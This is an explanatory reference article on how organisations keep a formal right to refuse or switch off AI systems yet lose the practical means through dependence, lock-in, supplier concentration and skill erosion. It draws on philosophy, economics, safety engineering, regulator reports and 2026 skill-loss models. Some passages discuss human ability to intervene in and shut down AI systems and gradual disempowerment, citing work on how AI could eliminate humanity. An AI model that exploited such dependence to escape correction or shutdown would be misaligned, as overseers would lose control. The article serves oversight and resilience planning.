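# When AI can be refused on paper but not in practice: dependence, lock-in and how to test for it

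## What does it mean for refusal to be permitted but impractical?

People and organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often keep a right to overrule, stop or replace them. The right may come from a statute, a supply contract or an internal procedure. To use it, they need people who can do the work without AI, time to bring those people in, money, and an alternative to the current system. An organisation can lose these and still have the right, in which case refusal is permitted but impractical.

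In a hypothetical example, a hospital's radiology department receives 400 scans a day, which ten radiologists used to read at 40 a day each. The hospital then bought an AI system that drafts a report on every scan for a radiologist to check and sign. Four radiologists left and the hospital did not replace them. The contract lets the hospital cancel for any reason with 30 days' notice, but without the system the six remaining radiologists could read only 240 scans a day. Because 300 of the daily scans come from emergency and cancer patients who cannot wait, cancelling would leave 60 urgent scans unread each day.

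The obstacle to switching off the hospital's system is the hospital's dependence on it. The system would stop as soon as someone switched it off, so this is a different problem from an AI system that resists shutdown.

### Formal and practical refusal

Formal refusal is a right or authority, in law, contract or procedure, to reject an AI system or its output. Practical refusal is the ability to exercise that right or authority in the time available, at a cost the holder can bear, while keeping up the minimum acceptable service. The hospital can refuse formally but not practically.

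A working definition makes the idea testable. It is this reference's own and has no legal standing:

> Refusal is practical for a given refuser, scope and deadline if the minimum acceptable service survives and the cost is bearable.

The refuser is whoever holds the right to refuse. The scope is what they refuse, and the deadline is the date by which the refusal must take effect. The minimum acceptable service is the lowest output that avoids unacceptable harm when the system stops, which in the hospital is 300 scans a day. Whether the service can meet that minimum depends on the fallback, which is the people, tools and procedures that do the work when the AI system is not in use. The hospital's fallback is six radiologists.

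The words "minimum" and "bearable" in the definition leave room for abuse. An organisation that sets its "minimum" at whatever it now produces with AI will find every refusal impossible, because no fallback will match that output. Similarly, a manager who dislikes a cost can call it unbearable. Both thresholds are meaningful only if the organisation sets them before anyone proposes to refuse.

The cost has five parts:

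- Lost output. The hospital's 100 non-urgent scans a day would queue even if it managed to read all the urgent ones.
- Replacement: the price of another system or of extra staff, including the work of moving records and connecting new software to old.
- Retraining, for staff who have stopped doing the task unaided or who never learned to.
- Penalties, such as cancellation fees, or damages to customers whose deadlines the organisation misses.
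- Ground lost to competitors who go on using AI while the refuser does not.

An organisation mostly pays for replacement, retraining and cancellation once, so it can save up for them. But it keeps losing output and falling behind competitors for as long as it refuses the AI system. A firm might therefore manage comfortably without its system for a week and still be unable to give it up.

### Who refuses, and what they refuse

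A member of the public, a member of staff, an organisation or a state may refuse one AI output, one system, one supplier, or any use of AI for a task. The Pentagon, a state body, refused one supplier when it removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A radiologist who rejects a single AI-drafted report is making an override, which is a human decision to reject or change one output.

Refusal can be easy when it covers one version of a product but impractical when it covers the whole product or all use of AI. Suppose the hospital's supplier still offers the previous version of its software, but a rival product would take four months to install and check, and recruiting radiologists to work without AI takes nine months.

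| What the hospital refuses | What it needs | Practical within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| One output (a draft report) | About twelve minutes for a radiologist to read the scan unaided | Yes |
| One system (the current version) | A day to go back to the previous version | Yes |
| One supplier | Four months to bring in a rival product | No |
| AI for the whole task | Two more radiologists for the urgent scans, four for all of them; nine months | No |

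With a year's warning, the hospital could do everything in the table, provided it could pay the extra salaries. The length of the refusal also matters. If each radiologist could read ten more scans a day on overtime for a fortnight, the six of them would reach 300, so the hospital could switch the system off for those two weeks but not permanently. A manager who says "we can turn it off" and a colleague who says "we can't" may both be right if they have different scopes or dates in mind.

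Whether one person can refuse in practice can also depend on how many others refuse. Suppose the hospital promises patients a reading without AI if they ask for one. The department could handle twenty requests a day with a little overtime, but two hundred would require two more radiologists, whom it does not have.

### Is a costly option still an option?

Political philosophers have long argued over the same gap, mostly in connection with poverty. Those on one side call a freedom formal when no law forbids an act, and real or effective when the person can also carry it out. Philippe Van Parijs built a theory of the free society on this distinction. According to *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), such a society has a well-enforced structure of rights, each person in it owns herself, and each has the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want to do. The third condition separates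 real freedom from formal freedom, so a right to cancel that nobody can use in practice is only a formal freedom.

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher whose 1958 essay on liberty still frames the debate, instead separated liberty from the conditions for exercising it. If a man is too poor, ignorant or feeble to use his legal rights, the liberty they confer "is nothing to him, but it is not thereby annihilated". On this view, the hospital is entirely free to cancel but lacks the means to do so.

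Berlin's position rests on two premises: that interference by other people reduces freedom while lack of means does not, and that to lack money is only to lack means. In *Freedom and Money*, G. A. Cohen disputed only the second, arguing that lack of money exposes a person to interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of someone who tries to take a jacket from a shop because they cannot pay for it. The shopkeeper or the police will probably stop them.

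Cohen's argument applies to some obstacles to refusing AI better than others. A hospital that ends a contract early without paying the cancellation fee can expect a lawsuit, which is interference in Cohen's sense. But if the hospital can't stop using AI because it lacks trained radiologists, nobody is interfering with it. Missing staff and lost skill are a lack of ability, and in the body of his article Cohen set aside whether that alone reduces freedom.

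Thomas Hobbes took a narrower view than Berlin of what takes away liberty, counting only physical obstacles. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, traces this view to the present through Hillel Steiner, who holds that even a threat leaves a person's liberty intact. On this view, a mugger's victim is free to keep his wallet even though he will be stabbed if he does. By the same reasoning, the hospital is free to cancel tomorrow and take the consequences.

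Other philosophers in Hobbes's tradition, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, answer this without a new idea of freedom by pointing to what Garnett calls conjunctive freedoms. A person may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach, yet unable to do both because they are far apart. The mugger's victim is free to keep his wallet but has lost the freedom to keep it and also stay unhurt. Practical refusal has the same structure. The hospital can cancel the system, and it can have every urgent scan read, but it cannot do both in the same month.

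Many writers on liberty, as Garnett notes, count only obstacles that other people create. Since the hospital let its own radiologists go, these writers might call its position unfortunate but not unfree. The choice of word matters little, because the hospital's staff and scans rule out the same combination of options either way. Berlin himself thought the duty to provide education, health and decent living standards was just as stringent, even though it concerned something other than liberty.

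Steiner's side does have a practical point. People often say they cannot do something when they mean it would require a greater sacrifice than they are willing to make, and how much sacrifice is justified depends on the harm of carrying on. If the hospital discovered that its system was causing radiologists to miss one tumour in five, leaving 60 urgent scans unread each day might be less harmful than continuing to use it. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a bare claim that refusal is impossible. The claim should state what would be lost by refusing and include an estimate of the harm from continued use.

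### Early statements of the problem

The idea that people might keep authority over machines but become unable to exercise it is more than 160 years old. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would evolve until they held supremacy over mankind. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible in the present condition of human affairs, the objection would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

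No machine in the letter disobeys anyone. Butler says that machines depend entirely on people to feed, repair and reproduce them, and that people will probably be better off under their rule. He still counts this as servitude, because people can no longer do without machines. His test is too broad, because he demands that society give up all machines at once. A society could fail it and still be able to scrap any particular machine it disliked.

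Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines are subject to human criticism in theory, but the criticism may come long after it could have done any good. He therefore rejected the common belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the line on any day of those six months, but he did not know that he needed to.

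The obstacle Wiener described comes from speed and missing information, not dependence. He compared the operator's position to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he gets no feedback about where his limbs are, so he cannot stand. An organisation can face both this obstacle and dependence. The hospital would need to notice that its drafts had gone wrong, and would then still need the extra radiologists.

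Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, focused on dependence. In a passage from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reproduced in Carr's *Eliza's World* (2008), he observed that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in the parts that removing it would fatally damage the whole. He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some activities may be "an irreversible commitment". He also argued that the need for computers followed their adoption. Post-war society did not need the computer to survive, he wrote, but government, business and industry adopted it eagerly, and it became essential to society in the form that the computer had helped to shape.

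Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, replied in *The Machine That Made Us*, a post on his blog The Technium. He replaced "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's paragraph and found that it read just as well. Printing and writing also became indispensable and irreversible, and he thinks people are better off for them, so these traits alone are no reason to worry about computers or AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats dependence as a harm in itself, but it applies only to dependence on a technology as a whole. A country that could never give up printing can still drop a bad printer and hire another, and that freedom is part of what makes the larger dependence tolerable. Kelly's comparison also relies on knowing that printing turned out well, whereas the ability to refuse is most valuable when nobody yet knows how a technology will turn out.

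### Reversible in practice

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the common reply that people can always switch off a dangerous computer. They write that this reply assumes someone can spot the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt them without creating a greater hazard. Section 13.3 concerns dependence, which undermines the last assumption. An organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. They tie this question to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society as people hand more and more functions to AI.

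Later in the same chapter, Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that determine the capacity to intervene: the ability to locate the process, the ability to observe what it does, the ability to act with effective authority, the ability to isolate or interrupt the right components, how far important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback exists. They do not say how the six combine or give a scale for measuring them. Even so, the list helps identify the hospital's problems as dependence and fallback, neither of which appears in a contract. The hospital meets the other four conditions, since it knows where its system runs, sees every draft, has authority under its contract, and has the switch.

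They propose independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures, and with these in place they do not regard the loss of control as inevitable. Independence is a demanding requirement. A second AI product is a poor fallback if it runs on the same underlying model as the first, because the fault that makes the hospital refuse one may well be present in the other. The argument is entirely conceptual, and section 13.3 contains no example of a real organisation that lost its alternatives and no estimate of the losses from an interruption.

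## How does an organisation become unable to work without an AI system?

Organisations usually lose the practical ability to refuse an AI system through a series of decisions that each made sense at the time. In an invented example, a government office employs 60 caseworkers who each decide 20 benefit claims a week, or 1,200 in total. It then buys an AI system that reads each file and drafts a decision for a caseworker to check and sign. Three years later, 15 caseworkers handle 3,000 claims a week. The office is still allowed to stop using the system, but its caseworkers could not handle that many claims without it.

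### How dependence builds up

The office starts by fitting its software and working methods to one model. Programmers write code that sends it each file, caseworkers reword their instructions until its drafts have the right form, and managers design checklists around the mistakes it tends to make. Another model would need different instructions and make different mistakes. But the office still has 60 people whose job is to decide cases, so it could go back to unaided work within days. Many financial firms have got at least this far. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 63% of the firms it surveyed run internal workflows on outside suppliers' foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies build on.

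The organisation's data and approvals then become tied to the system. The supplier's servers hold years of drafts, corrections and notes, perhaps in a format that no other product can read. The office's lawyers, auditors and data-protection officer have approved this system for this task, and they would have to review any replacement from scratch. The supplier may also be free to change the model. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a UK forum with co-chairs from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, discussed how little control financial firms may have over such changes, which often come at short notice. An office that stays with its supplier to avoid new approvals may therefore still need them when the model changes.

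Next, the office stops replacing caseworkers who leave, because each one can check 200 AI drafts a week but decide only 20 cases unaided. The number of caseworkers falls from 60 to 15. Saving those salaries may have been the reason for buying the system, but the office also loses most of its ability to work without AI, because 15 people can decide only 300 cases a week unaided.

With AI, the same 15 people can handle 3,000 cases a week, more than the 1,200 that come in. The ministry uses the spare capacity by closing two other offices, which had 90 caseworkers between them, and sending their 1,800 weekly cases to this one. In other organisations the extra work might arrive without anyone deciding on it, because people are more likely to make a claim when they hear that it now takes days instead of months.

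The ministry then bases its budget and its promises on the system's output. Its three offices used to employ 150 caseworkers and now employ 15. At £40,000 each, that saves £5.4 million a year in salaries, which the ministry spends on something else. It also promises claimants a decision within two weeks. To refuse the system, the ministry would have to find that money again and break its promise.

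By this time, the director who introduced the system may have been promoted for it. If she switches it off, she will have to explain a growing queue and admit that she let go the staff who could have prevented it.

| Stage | Caseworkers | Cases a week | Extra caseworkers needed without AI | Weekly growth of the backlog until they start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software connected | 60 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
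| Posts removed | 15 | 1,200 | 45 | 900 |
| Workload expanded | 15 | 3,000 | 135 | 2,700 |

In this office, two-thirds of the final shortage comes from the larger workload rather than the staff cuts. If all 45 former caseworkers came back, the office could decide 1,200 cases a week but would still fall behind by 1,800 cases each week. A reviewer who only compares today's staff numbers with those before AI would therefore underestimate the problem.

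Recruitment also takes time. If the office could train 15 new caseworkers every four weeks, it would need 36 weeks to reach 150. By then 54,000 cases would be waiting, equal to 18 weeks of new claims. The full 150 could only keep up with new claims, so clearing the queue would take more people. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the 15 who stayed may no longer be able to decide 20 cases a week unaided after three years of checking drafts.

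As in the hospital, the office might still be able to stop using the system for a short time. If no more than 300 cases a week are urgent, the 15 caseworkers could decide those by hand while the supplier fixed a fault, but after a fortnight 5,400 cases would be waiting. The system could clear that backlog only if it normally runs below full capacity.

### The economics of leaving

The switching cost of a system is the expense and effort of leaving it for another one or for none. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that users stay even though they would now choose differently. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) surveyed the economic research on both in *Coordination and Lock-In*. They write that switching costs bind customers to their early choices when products are incompatible. Customers then don't move when another supplier becomes more efficient, and their current supplier gains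 market power over them.

Suppose it would cost the office £600,000 to move to an equally good rival system on a three-year contract. Its current supplier can then charge up to £200,000 a year more than the rival before the office would save anything by leaving. Suppliers know this, so they compete for new customers with low introductory prices. These discounts may offset some of what a customer overpays later, so in purely financial terms lock-in can be a fair bargain. But an early discount is little help to an office that wants to leave because the system is wrongly rejecting claims.

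Suppliers have reasons to make it hard for customers to leave. Switching costs discourage suppliers from trying to win each other's customers, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, often profit more from incompatible products than from compatible ones, even when incompatibility is inefficient. They think firms probably choose incompatibility too often and favour policies that promote compatibility.

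Some of what the office spends has value only while it stays with one supplier, which the economist Oliver Williamson called asset specificity. Examples are code written for that supplier's product and a caseworker's feel for the errors its model makes. Laptops and knowledge of benefit law are useful with any system, or with none. Before signing, the office can choose among many suppliers, but Williamson pointed out that once it has spent money adapting to one, the others no longer compete on equal terms. A supplier can also become dependent if it builds something for a single customer, which gives that customer some bargaining power. But a company that sells one model to thousands of customers depends little on any one of them.

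Connecting a rival system would cost the office another £600,000, which is a reason to keep the present one. The £600,000 it has already spent on connecting the present system is not itself a reason, because that money is gone whether or not the office switches.

Changing supplier would cost the office a one-off £600,000, but giving up AI would cost the ministry £5.4 million every year for 135 more caseworkers. Research on switching costs is mostly about customers who leave one vendor for another, so it is better at explaining why the office puts up with a bad supplier than why it cannot manage without any supplier.

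### Managers who see the danger and carry on

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) approaches dependence through safety engineering. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), engineers describe an organisation as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, who may be a person, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback from it. Accidents happen when the controller fails to keep the process within safe limits. Analysts use a related technique, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to identify how each instruction could go wrong. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or end it too early or too late.

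Switching off an AI system is one such instruction, and Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should give it but don't. They trace this to four kinds of dependence:

- Economic: the organisation relies on the system for revenue or to keep up with competitors.
- Operational: stopping would seriously disrupt a service.
- Political: powerful people have invested in AI and resist limits on it.
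- Psychological: decision-makers have staked money and reputation on the project, which makes them slow to admit that it has gone wrong.

In one hypothetical example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to scan chat messages for bomb plots. The people overseeing the agent come to rely on it so heavily that they keep using its output after it makes errors, and never correct the underlying fault.

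Barrett and colleagues worked out these scenarios to help find hazards, by reasoning through each part of a simple control loop rather than studying real organisations. They call the list preliminary, and it does not show how often controllers behave this way. They also largely leave out the layers of management above the controller. Those layers matter in the benefits office because the director can switch the system off, but only the ministry can pay for 135 caseworkers.

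The label "lack of willingness" covers two different problems in this scenario. A director may be able to stop the system safely but refuse because she would look foolish, or she may want to stop it but have nobody to do the work. To find out which problem it has, the ministry could give the decision to someone with no stake in the project. If that person would also keep the system running, the shortage of staff is a bigger problem than the director's fear of looking foolish.

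It may be hard to judge whether an organisation could work without its AI systems, because many organisations don't know what those systems contribute. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of financial firms said the value of AI was difficult to measure, as did 76% of large institutions. While 40% said AI had increased their profits, 43% saw no change. A firm can become dependent on a system that hasn't increased its profits, because it becomes dependent by giving up staff and alternatives.

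The safety engineer Nancy Leveson observed that controls often decay as organisations grow complacent or circumstances change. Barrett and colleagues follow her in recommending regular audits and a review of each significant change before it happens. The ministry could have held such a review before it closed the two other offices, when keeping the option to refuse would have been much cheaper than rebuilding it.

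### Refusing something that another company controls

So far the office has dealt directly with the company that makes its AI system, but organisations often buy ordinary business software with AI inside it. Suppose the office's case-management program has a drafting feature that runs on a second company's model, in a third company's data centre. The office has a contract only with the program's maker. If the office objects to the model, it can ask the program's maker to use another one or to let customers turn the feature off. If the maker refuses, the office has to give up the whole program, including the part that stores its files.

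The office might not know which model it is using. The Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* advises lawyers that suppliers may change how they use AI during a contract, and that services added later may receive less scrutiny. If a supplier uses AI both to do the work and to check it, the customer can no longer treat those checks as independent. The article recommends contract terms that require notice before a model changes, give the customer a place to test the new version, and let it postpone the change if the risk is unacceptable. These terms give the office time to object to a new version, but it still has to find an alternative.

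The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes five layers in the supply of generative AI: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models, and the applications that people use. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) explains that building a model takes so much money and scarce talent that a bank's choice is often between using an outside model and using no generative AI at all. A bank that replaces one application with a competitor's may also, without realising it, still depend on the same model or cloud.

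Of the financial firms that the Cambridge researchers surveyed, 76% use OpenAI's models, 57% use Google's and 35% use Anthropic's, and the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80%. According to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), the survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and the researchers called the reliance on OpenAI a "notable critical third-party risk consideration". The Financial Stability Board cites earlier surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which the top three model providers made up 44% of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

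These numbers measure use, which is only loosely related to dependence. The Cambridge percentages add up to well over 100, so many firms must have more than one supplier. But a bank that answers customers with one model and writes software with another has two suppliers and no backup for either task. Firms can also use AI without depending on it. The British firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that third parties had set up for them as highly material, which suggests that in 2024 they could have dropped most of them without much harm. To measure dependence, regulators would need to know how long each system would take to replace and how much that would cost the firm. The Financial Stability Board lists both among its suggested indicators, but found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether firms could substitute one AI service for another.

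Smaller institutions are probably in a weaker position. Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance* reports on a discussion paper in which South Africa's financial regulators note that most AI users other than the largest banks depend entirely on outside vendors for material functions. The regulators ask what would happen if many institutions relied on the same model or vendor. They compare this to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted banks in several countries in July 2024, although that was not an AI failure.

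The evidence on whether customers leave their provider is better for cloud computing, where most companies run their AI. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year.

Some of those customers may stay because they are content, and customers told the CMA that they value the quality and innovation on offer. But the CMA also found barriers that lock customers into their initial choice. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, their services have different features and interfaces, and what staff learn on one cloud doesn't fully transfer to another. Many customers think switching is not worthwhile. These findings concern cloud services in general, and in July 2025 the CMA judged that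 AI had not yet materially changed competition between providers.

States can also become dependent on AI systems. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warned in July 2026 that the concentration of leading AI companies outside the EU exposes it to "strategic dependency", according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that American regulators are asking banks how they can shut down autonomous systems. A bank could know how to shut a system down and still have no plan for doing the work without it.

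### What modular design and spare suppliers can fix

An organisation can design its systems to lower many of these costs. The office could put a layer of its own software between its case files and the model, so that it has to change only one component when it changes models. It could also keep its records in an open format, save a set of past cases to test any new model, and sign contracts with two suppliers. The rating agency Moody's, quoted in Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent*, says banks can use open-source models or work with several providers. The Financial Stability Board says firms can run open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, on their own machines.

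Regulators and new tools may both make it easier to switch cloud provider. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to remove egress fees for UK customers who switch provider, for at least 180 days. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to some degree. It cautioned that the effect on customers' choice was not yet clear. It also planned to investigate Microsoft's business software from May 2026, partly because AI is becoming embedded in familiar workplace programs.

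Suppose these measures cut the office's cost of changing supplier from £600,000 to £60,000, and the time from several months to a week. The supplier could then overcharge by only £20,000 a year, and the office could drop a faulty product before it did much damage. The reply is therefore largely right about refusing one system or one supplier.

But the office has to keep testing the spare model on current cases and renewing its approval, or the spare will not be ready when needed. Two suppliers that share a cloud can also fail together. Adding more suppliers has its own risk, as the Financial Stability Board warns that a firm with too many providers may struggle to manage the complexity. An open-weight model on the office's own machines avoids the shared cloud, but someone has to buy and maintain the machines.

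Even with a second model, the office would need 135 more caseworkers if a court ruled that AI may not draft benefit decisions, or if both models turned out to be biased against the same claimants.

The remedy is to keep some of the caseworkers. If the ministry decided that 1,200 cases a week was the minimum acceptable service, the office would need 60 caseworkers instead of 15. The extra 45 would cost £1.8 million a year, a third of what the ministry saves in salaries. They could decide 900 of the 3,000 weekly cases unaided, which would keep them in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the AI-drafted ones. A private firm might find the same expense harder to justify, because competitors that kept no reserve could undercut it.

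## How does lost skill raise the cost of going back?

After three years of checking AI drafts, the benefits office's 15 caseworkers may have become slower at deciding claims themselves. This is skill erosion, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided because an AI system now does it. Skill erosion can reinforce itself, because people who use AI practise less, their unaided work gets slower or worse, and AI then looks more attractive for the next task.

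Researchers published several mathematical models of this loop in 2026. The four described here all produce bistability under some conditions, meaning that two different outcomes are stable in the same circumstances. One office might keep deciding claims by hand while another, with the same software and the same claims, uses AI for everything, and neither drifts towards the other. Bistability leads to hysteresis, where removing the cause of a change does not undo the change. If a temporary discount leads the first office to switch to AI, it may keep using AI after the price goes back up.

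### A model of adoption and return

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, imagines a large population of people who each do a task either with AI or without it. A person's skill, s, lies between 0 and 1 and equals the value of their unaided work. AI-assisted work has the value b, whoever does it. Skill moves at a rate λ:

- Without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
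- With AI: ds/dt = −λs

From time to time each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person copies them with this probability:

- P = ½ + (β/2) × (colleague's payoff − own payoff)

Lambiotte sets β at 0.8 and λ at 0.2, and uses the average time between reconsiderations as the unit of time. If people reconsider once a week, skills take about five weeks to adapt. The week is only an illustration, because nobody has fitted the model to data.

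Suppose b, a caseworker's weekly output with AI, is 0.6 units. A fully skilled caseworker produces 1 unit a week unaided, so switching to AI lowers her output. If she switches, her skill after t weeks is e^(−0.2t). If it has fallen below 0.6 when she goes back to working unaided, she will produce less than she would with AI until it passes 0.6 again.

| Weeks of AI use | Skill left | Weeks of relearning to reach 0.6 | Output lost by then, in weeks of expert work |
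|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 1.11 |

The last column shows a switching cost. Lambiotte points out that, unlike most switching costs in economics, it comes from leaving AI rather than adopting it, and it grows the longer people use AI. In the table it also levels off, because skill cannot fall below zero.

To see what this does to a whole population, let x be the share of people who use AI and m the average skill of those who don't. The two groups meet equally often from either side, so only the difference in copying probabilities changes x:

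- dx/dt = βx(1 − x)(b − m)

AI therefore spreads when its performance, b, is higher than m, the average skill of the people who still work without it. In a population of experts, m is 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1.

In a population where everyone uses AI, a person who gives it up starts with no skill. At b = 0.6, she has a 0.74 probability of copying an AI user she looks at, while an AI user who looks at her has a 0.26 probability of copying her. If payoffs didn't affect copying, she would work unaided for two weeks on average before returning to AI, and her average skill over that time would be 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. Because payoffs do affect copying, the least skilled return to AI first, which raises the average to 0.32. Unaided work can spread only if that average is higher than b, so AI users go back only when b falls below 0.32. Experts, however, adopt AI when b rises above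 1. Between 0.32 and 1, both ways of working are stable.

Lambiotte tested for hysteresis in simulated populations of 10,000 people, who now made 2% of their decisions at random. This randomness narrows the range of b in which both outcomes are stable to between 0.48 and 0.82. Each population began with little AI use at b = 0.6. Lambiotte raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later lowered it back to 0.6. After a 15-week boost, all 20 populations returned to unaided work. After 16 weeks, 30% of the populations stayed with AI, and after 17 weeks, all of them did.

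Halving the speed at which skills erode lengthened the boost needed for lock-in from 16 weeks to 21, but did not change the two thresholds. Doubling the speed of relearning raised the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49. Retraining therefore matters at least as much as slowing skill loss for an organisation that wants to be able to go back.

It also matters who has the skill. Lambiotte started several model populations with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. The population returned to unaided work when the people working without AI held enough of the skill, but everyone ended up using AI when AI users held most of it. With these settings, skill counted about three times as much toward a return if it belonged to someone working without AI, because an AI user's skill keeps eroding until they go back to unaided work. A reviewer who looked only at the average score on a staff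 test would miss this difference.

The lock-in depends heavily on people being short-sighted. In the example, a caseworker who has lost nearly all her skill would be ahead after about 11 weeks of unaided work, and would then produce up to 0.4 units a week more than with AI. The people in the model don't take this into account, because they compare only what they and their colleagues earn today. A manager who could plan a few months ahead and tolerate a temporary drop in output would order staff to go back to working without AI. The benefits office could not tolerate the drop, because its queue would grow by thousands of claims every week.

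Lambiotte also assumes that skill does not affect the quality of AI-assisted work. That is doubtful when caseworkers check drafts, because those who know benefit law will catch more mistakes. When Lambiotte let AI users benefit from their own skill, the range of b with two stable outcomes shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 in the most favourable case.

### How the other models differ

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use one equation for human capability, H, and one for the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D:

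- dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD
- dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

Here α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting (not the β in Lambiotte's model). People learn from the tasks they still do and forget in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is above their own (at a speed set by γ) and when other people delegate (at a speed set by δ). The factor H + ε makes learning depend on what people already know, so anyone who has lost almost all their skill relearns very slowly at first. The term ε, set at 0.01, represents the ability to learn from scratch.

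In simulations with 100 people, capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, then fell steeply around K = 0.85 and was 0.16 by K = 0.90. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, because a better AI system leaves people worse off without it.

They also write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their own equation gives a faster recovery. With α at 0.05 and no AI, capability rises from zero to one half in about 92 units of time. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, which is twice as long as recovery would take even if learning never sped up from its initial rate. A separate analysis in the main text gives about 78. Recovery in this model is slow but not practically impossible.

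In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because the results resemble each other. This counteracts lock-in, so two stable outcomes exist only if the effect of skill loss is stronger. In the simplest version, where everyone has the average skill, the population jumps to widespread AI use when the benefit of AI passes 0.925 and jumps back only when it drops below 0.325. Giving each person their own skill narrowed the range between these thresholds to 0.79–0.96 in one setting, because the people still working unaided are better than average and so remain worth copying. The loss of originality is relevant to novelists and designers, but it would not help a benefits office, whose decisions aren't valued for being original.

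*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who has no colleagues to copy and who delegates more when AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. The learner's skill can settle at either of two levels, depending on the starting point, whereas it settles at a single level if the share of delegated tasks is fixed. Making the AI more capable enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill.

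Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI can gain from using it at first and still end up performing worse than if they had never used it. A more capable AI can prolong the initial gain, so a pilot project of a few months could look like a success even if performance later suffers. The proof assumes that a person who keeps practising will eventually outperform the AI. If no human ever will, dependence does not reduce performance until someone has to work without the system.

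| Model | What makes people use AI | How skill comes back | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte | Colleagues who earn more with it | Steadily, with practice | Experts adopt above b = 1, AI users return below 0.32 |
| Park and colleagues | AI's lead over people, and social pressure | Very slowly from near zero, then faster | Capability falls steeply near K = 0.85 |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Colleagues who earn more with it, less so as AI work becomes common | Steadily, with practice | Two stable outcomes only if skill loss outweighs lost originality |
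| Huang and Vishnoi | Better results than one's own | Very slowly from near zero, then faster | Two stable outcomes if reliance adapts, one if it is fixed |

All four models assume that using AI erodes skill and that practice restores it. Their agreement shows that lock-in follows from these assumptions under a range of conditions, but it is not evidence that the assumptions hold for any particular job.

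### Keeping some work free of AI

Park and colleagues simulated rules that make people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, capability settled at 0.159 without such a rule and at 0.305, or 92% higher, when people had to do 20% of their tasks without AI.

People still lost more than three-fifths of their skill under the 20% rule, falling from about 0.8 to 0.305, so the 92% is not the share they kept. This result doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that a 20% rule would preserve the majority of human capability. Only the strictest rule in the simulation, at 40%, left capability above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient. People on both sides of the comparison also get some practice, because the AI fails 5% of the time even without a rule.

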